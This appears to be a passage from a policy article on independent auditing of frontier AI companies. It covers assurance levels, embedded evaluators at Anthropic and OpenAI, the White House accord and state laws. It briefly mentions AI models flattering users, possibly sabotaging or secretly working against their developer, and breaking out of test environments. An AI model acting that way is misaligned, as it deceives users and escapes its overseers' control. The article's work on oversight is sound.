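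Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. Several of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harm from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. For each risk, auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how its staff make decisions.

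They argue that an audit can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the company. An auditor may test the flagship product and miss an internal model with fewer safeguards. The company may relax a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the tests. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may do harm when other software lets it act over many steps. The model's weights may also be stored on a poorly protected server, even if the public product is well defended.

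Even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Records of computing power help auditors find such models, because a training run uses chips even if nobody tells the auditor about it.

Some parts of a company change faster than others, so Brundage and colleagues suggest a full review of governance once or twice a year, an extra review after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change daily. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

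### Four levels of assurance

No single audit can do all this at a reasonable price, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors accept fewer claims without verifying them. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Access | Confidence in the result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | No glaring problems found, but the auditor relies heavily on the company's word | $300,000–$600,000 |
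| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff across several teams | Rests mainly on evidence the auditor gathered; can expose carelessness and selective reporting | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; continuing access to internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Very likely to be correct; can expose most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
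| 4, very high | Continuous | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of that year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they were very unsure about both.

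Cost is a weak excuse for avoiding audits at the lower levels. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day searching its agents' old tests for break-ins, and a basic level 2 audit might cost it about as much as two days of that search.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a system card states that the company's safety committee reviewed the model before release.

A level 1 auditor would ask for a written statement, an organisation chart and the committee's papers on this model, and would interview a few key staff. This evidence could confirm that the committee exists and that the documents match the public claim, but it would not show whether someone wrote the minutes after the launch, or whether the committee spent ten minutes on a summary that left out the worst result.

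At level 2, the auditor would read the release checklist and any recorded staff concerns, then ask people in several teams how the decision was really made. The auditor would also rerun some of the tests the committee relied on and check that customers received the model the committee had reviewed. The paper's example of a level 2 finding is that "the release gate was followed for this deployment". That finding covers only one deployment, so the committee might never have seen a different model that the company used only internally. Managers planning a cover-up could also have kept the damaging messages out of the files.

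By level 3 the auditor would already be working with the company when the committee met, so backdating the minutes would be hard, and the auditor could see whether the chief executive had overruled the committee. A few senior people could still decide the matter privately beforehand, or interfere with the monitoring the auditor depended on.

A level 4 auditor would assume that the company might be lying. Secure logs would record which models had run on which chips, so a version hidden from the committee would show up as unexplained computing. Separate teams would make unannounced visits, and employees could earn a reward for exposing unexplained computing. The remaining risk would be a method of cheating that the checks' designers had not thought of.

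Confirming that a review took place doesn't show that it was any good. OpenAI's staff reviewed and approved the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. An auditor asked only to verify that the review happened would have confirmed that it did. The auditor would also have had to judge the review against a standard to discover that nobody had tested for flattery.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

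On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and discussed measures such as having company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

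Anthropic's terms had become more generous by 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

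Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may speak to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. This arrangement is the best suited to checking a claim about a safety committee, because METR can ask the people who attended the meetings and publish its conclusions about the company's practices.

These terms look much better than those of METR's earlier review, which Anthropic redacted heavily. But how much they help depends on the categories of information involved. Infobae reports that Anthropic still regards details about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and METR needs those details to explain how fast the company's research is moving.

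METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. If a reviewer in this tier publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic withheld permission.

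Anthropic named Faculty, rather than METR, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Faculty does not meet. In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

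### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

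- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a second, broader assessment still depends on agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
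- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish some findings.

These projects are useful and the evaluators are capable. As Zvi points out, though, they have less access than employees because the projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, so a claim that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed a model would remain as hard to verify as before.

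Apollo also accepted an unusual condition that it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee told Apollo that a review had been a formality, and no document proved it, OpenAI could keep the remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

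Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but it disclosed the lawsuit. The objection is sound, because a company that can turn down individual evaluators can avoid the ones it finds difficult.

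OpenAI may also have been careful because of legal risk. California sued it at about the same time, according to ITPro, and attorney general Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An evaluator's findings could become evidence against OpenAI, which helps to explain the tight terms. The same possibility gives the public a reason to want evaluators to have looser terms.

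### The White House accord and the state laws

The embedded evaluators depend on promises that a company can withdraw. So does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with Donald Trump on 29 September.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign the accord.

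The layers are sensible, and it matters that the auditor reports directly to the board, because managers may be responsible for the problem. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company can hire the auditor it prefers and agree on a narrow scope. The accord has no legal force if the company ignores a bad result, and the public may never hear about that result because the auditor reports to the board.

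Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developer still picks and pays the auditor. But the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks the law, so an unfavorable audit could have consequences that an embedded evaluator's unfavorable report to its host company does not.

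| Arrangement | Who picks and pays | What the public sees | If the result is bad | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic picks; METR takes no fee | METR's reports, with limited redactions | METR can publish it | Six people at work since October |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic picks and pays | Terms unsettled in October | Terms unsettled in October | Partnership announced |
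| OpenAI's four evaluators | OpenAI picks; METR takes no fee | Reports, under terms that differ for each evaluator | Apollo can publish it, with redactions | Agreements signed |
| White House accord | The company picks; no common auditor | No public report required | The board committee should see that the company fixes it | Signed; OpenAI counts its four agreements towards it |
| Illinois | The company picks and pays | A summary | The state can act if the company broke the law | Nothing until 2028 |

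Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. A public register would help buyers tell qualified auditors from unqualified ones, but it wouldn't oblige any developer to hire an auditor. SB 813, as introduced, would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certification would give a developer some protection if someone sued it over harm. Companies would then have a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. In November 2026 the Carnegie report still described a stronger system of evaluation and assessment as something California would need to build.

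### What makes an evaluator independent

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and the freedom to publish. Few people would dispute this list, but there is disagreement about what each item requires, beginning with money.

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money." METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes one reason to please a company, but few auditors could work this way.

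In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. Auditors of frontier AI would find it hard to stay below that limit because there are so few developers to audit. An auditor that earned all its income in equal shares from five developers would get 20% from each. It could reduce that dependence by taking on other customers, or somebody else could pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the audited company, but under Anthropic's deal with Faculty, the audited company still pays.

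An evaluator that takes no fee from a company can still have a conflict of interest. If it might one day sell itself to that company, it has a reason to stay on good terms. Zvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Financial auditors deal with similar problems through limits on shareholdings, waiting periods before someone moves between an auditor and its client, and public disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI, but because there are so few experts, they would let recent employees do specific technical work under a lead auditor who has no stake in the company.

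Evaluators have begun to write shared rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, set up to develop common standards, recommends a standard called AEF-1 as a baseline for contracts. Under AEF-1, payment can't depend on the result, and evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and choose their own methods and criteria for success. On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on access. Such terms are effective only if evaluators are willing to turn down companies that refuse them, although an evaluator that does so loses the chance to learn about the company.

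Readers also need to know the terms of each review. Researchers proposed in 2025 that each evaluation come with an *audit card*, a short record of who did the work, its scope and methods, what access the evaluators had, and who could review or change the result. METR disclosed one of these facts when it noted OpenAI's right to approve its June post. If every evaluator disclosed all of them, readers could see that Apollo and Transluce are working at the same company under different rules.

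Employees who talk to evaluators need protection too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear could make interviews less useful, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

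California's whistleblower rules would be of limited help, because SB 53's special protections don't cover reports to an outside evaluator. A contract could fill the gap by allowing staff to answer an evaluator's questions without being disciplined, with agreed exceptions such as customer data.

### Six people and millions of transcripts

Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established practice behind them, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

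Auditors can't read every transcript, but they can read a sample. Suppose six people each read 100 randomly chosen transcripts a day for 50 working days, or 30,000 in total. If one transcript in 10,000 showed a model breaking out of its test environment, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If only one in ten million did, the chance would fall to 0.3%. A small team can find common problems but will probably miss rare ones, even if they are disastrous, unless it can search all the records or an employee tells it where to look.

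AI can do some of the searching, though it proved unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialist evaluators team up with law firms, accountants and security testers, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. This would free the few AI specialists for the work only they can do. Illinois still had good reason to delay its audit requirement until 2028, given the shortage.

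### Letting outsiders near the secrets

Every evaluator with deep access is another person who could leak a company's secrets or lose a laptop. The public is also at risk, because stolen weights can be used without any of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes some protection. The six evaluators work on company hardware, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the group's material.

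Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a company that sees them can train its model to pass. Google DeepMind staff wrote of a pilot there that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' information, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

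These methods can stop leaks, but they don't settle what an evaluator may publish. To judge a risk, readers may need information that the company regards as a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing a rule from financial auditing for cases where the company won't show that information even to the auditor. If the company has no good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, to discourage companies from hiding documents.

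### When an audit certifies paperwork

Companies can pass an audit and still fail badly. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses showed the danger of auditors who depend on a few large clients, and Boeing's 737 MAX, where the manufacturer did too much of the certification itself. The public tends to believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise much less. A developer would exploit the same misunderstanding if it advertised a three-week, level 1 audit as proof of safety.

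Illinois's compliance audits are especially exposed to this problem. If a developer's framework says only that a committee will consider the evidence, an auditor can find the developer compliant by confirming that the committee did so. The auditor would still catch a company whose committee hadn't considered the evidence, which outsiders can't reliably do today. To judge more than whether a company followed its own framework, the auditor needs standards that the company didn't write.

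Brundage and colleagues admit that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed standard exists. The science of testing is also weak. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing several interacting agents instead of one model adds so many sources of variation that "It's a mess" (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An auditor could not justify certifying today that a model would behave safely in the world, because nobody knows how to show that.

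That objection applies much more to judging safety than to checking facts. An auditor doesn't need settled science to find out whether a committee met, which version it reviewed, what the test results were that day, or whether anyone objected. Auditors could start checking these facts now, while researchers work on the harder tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit oversee the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. It would write standards for the government to approve, and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. They prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Until such a body exists, a developer can look for a lenient auditor.
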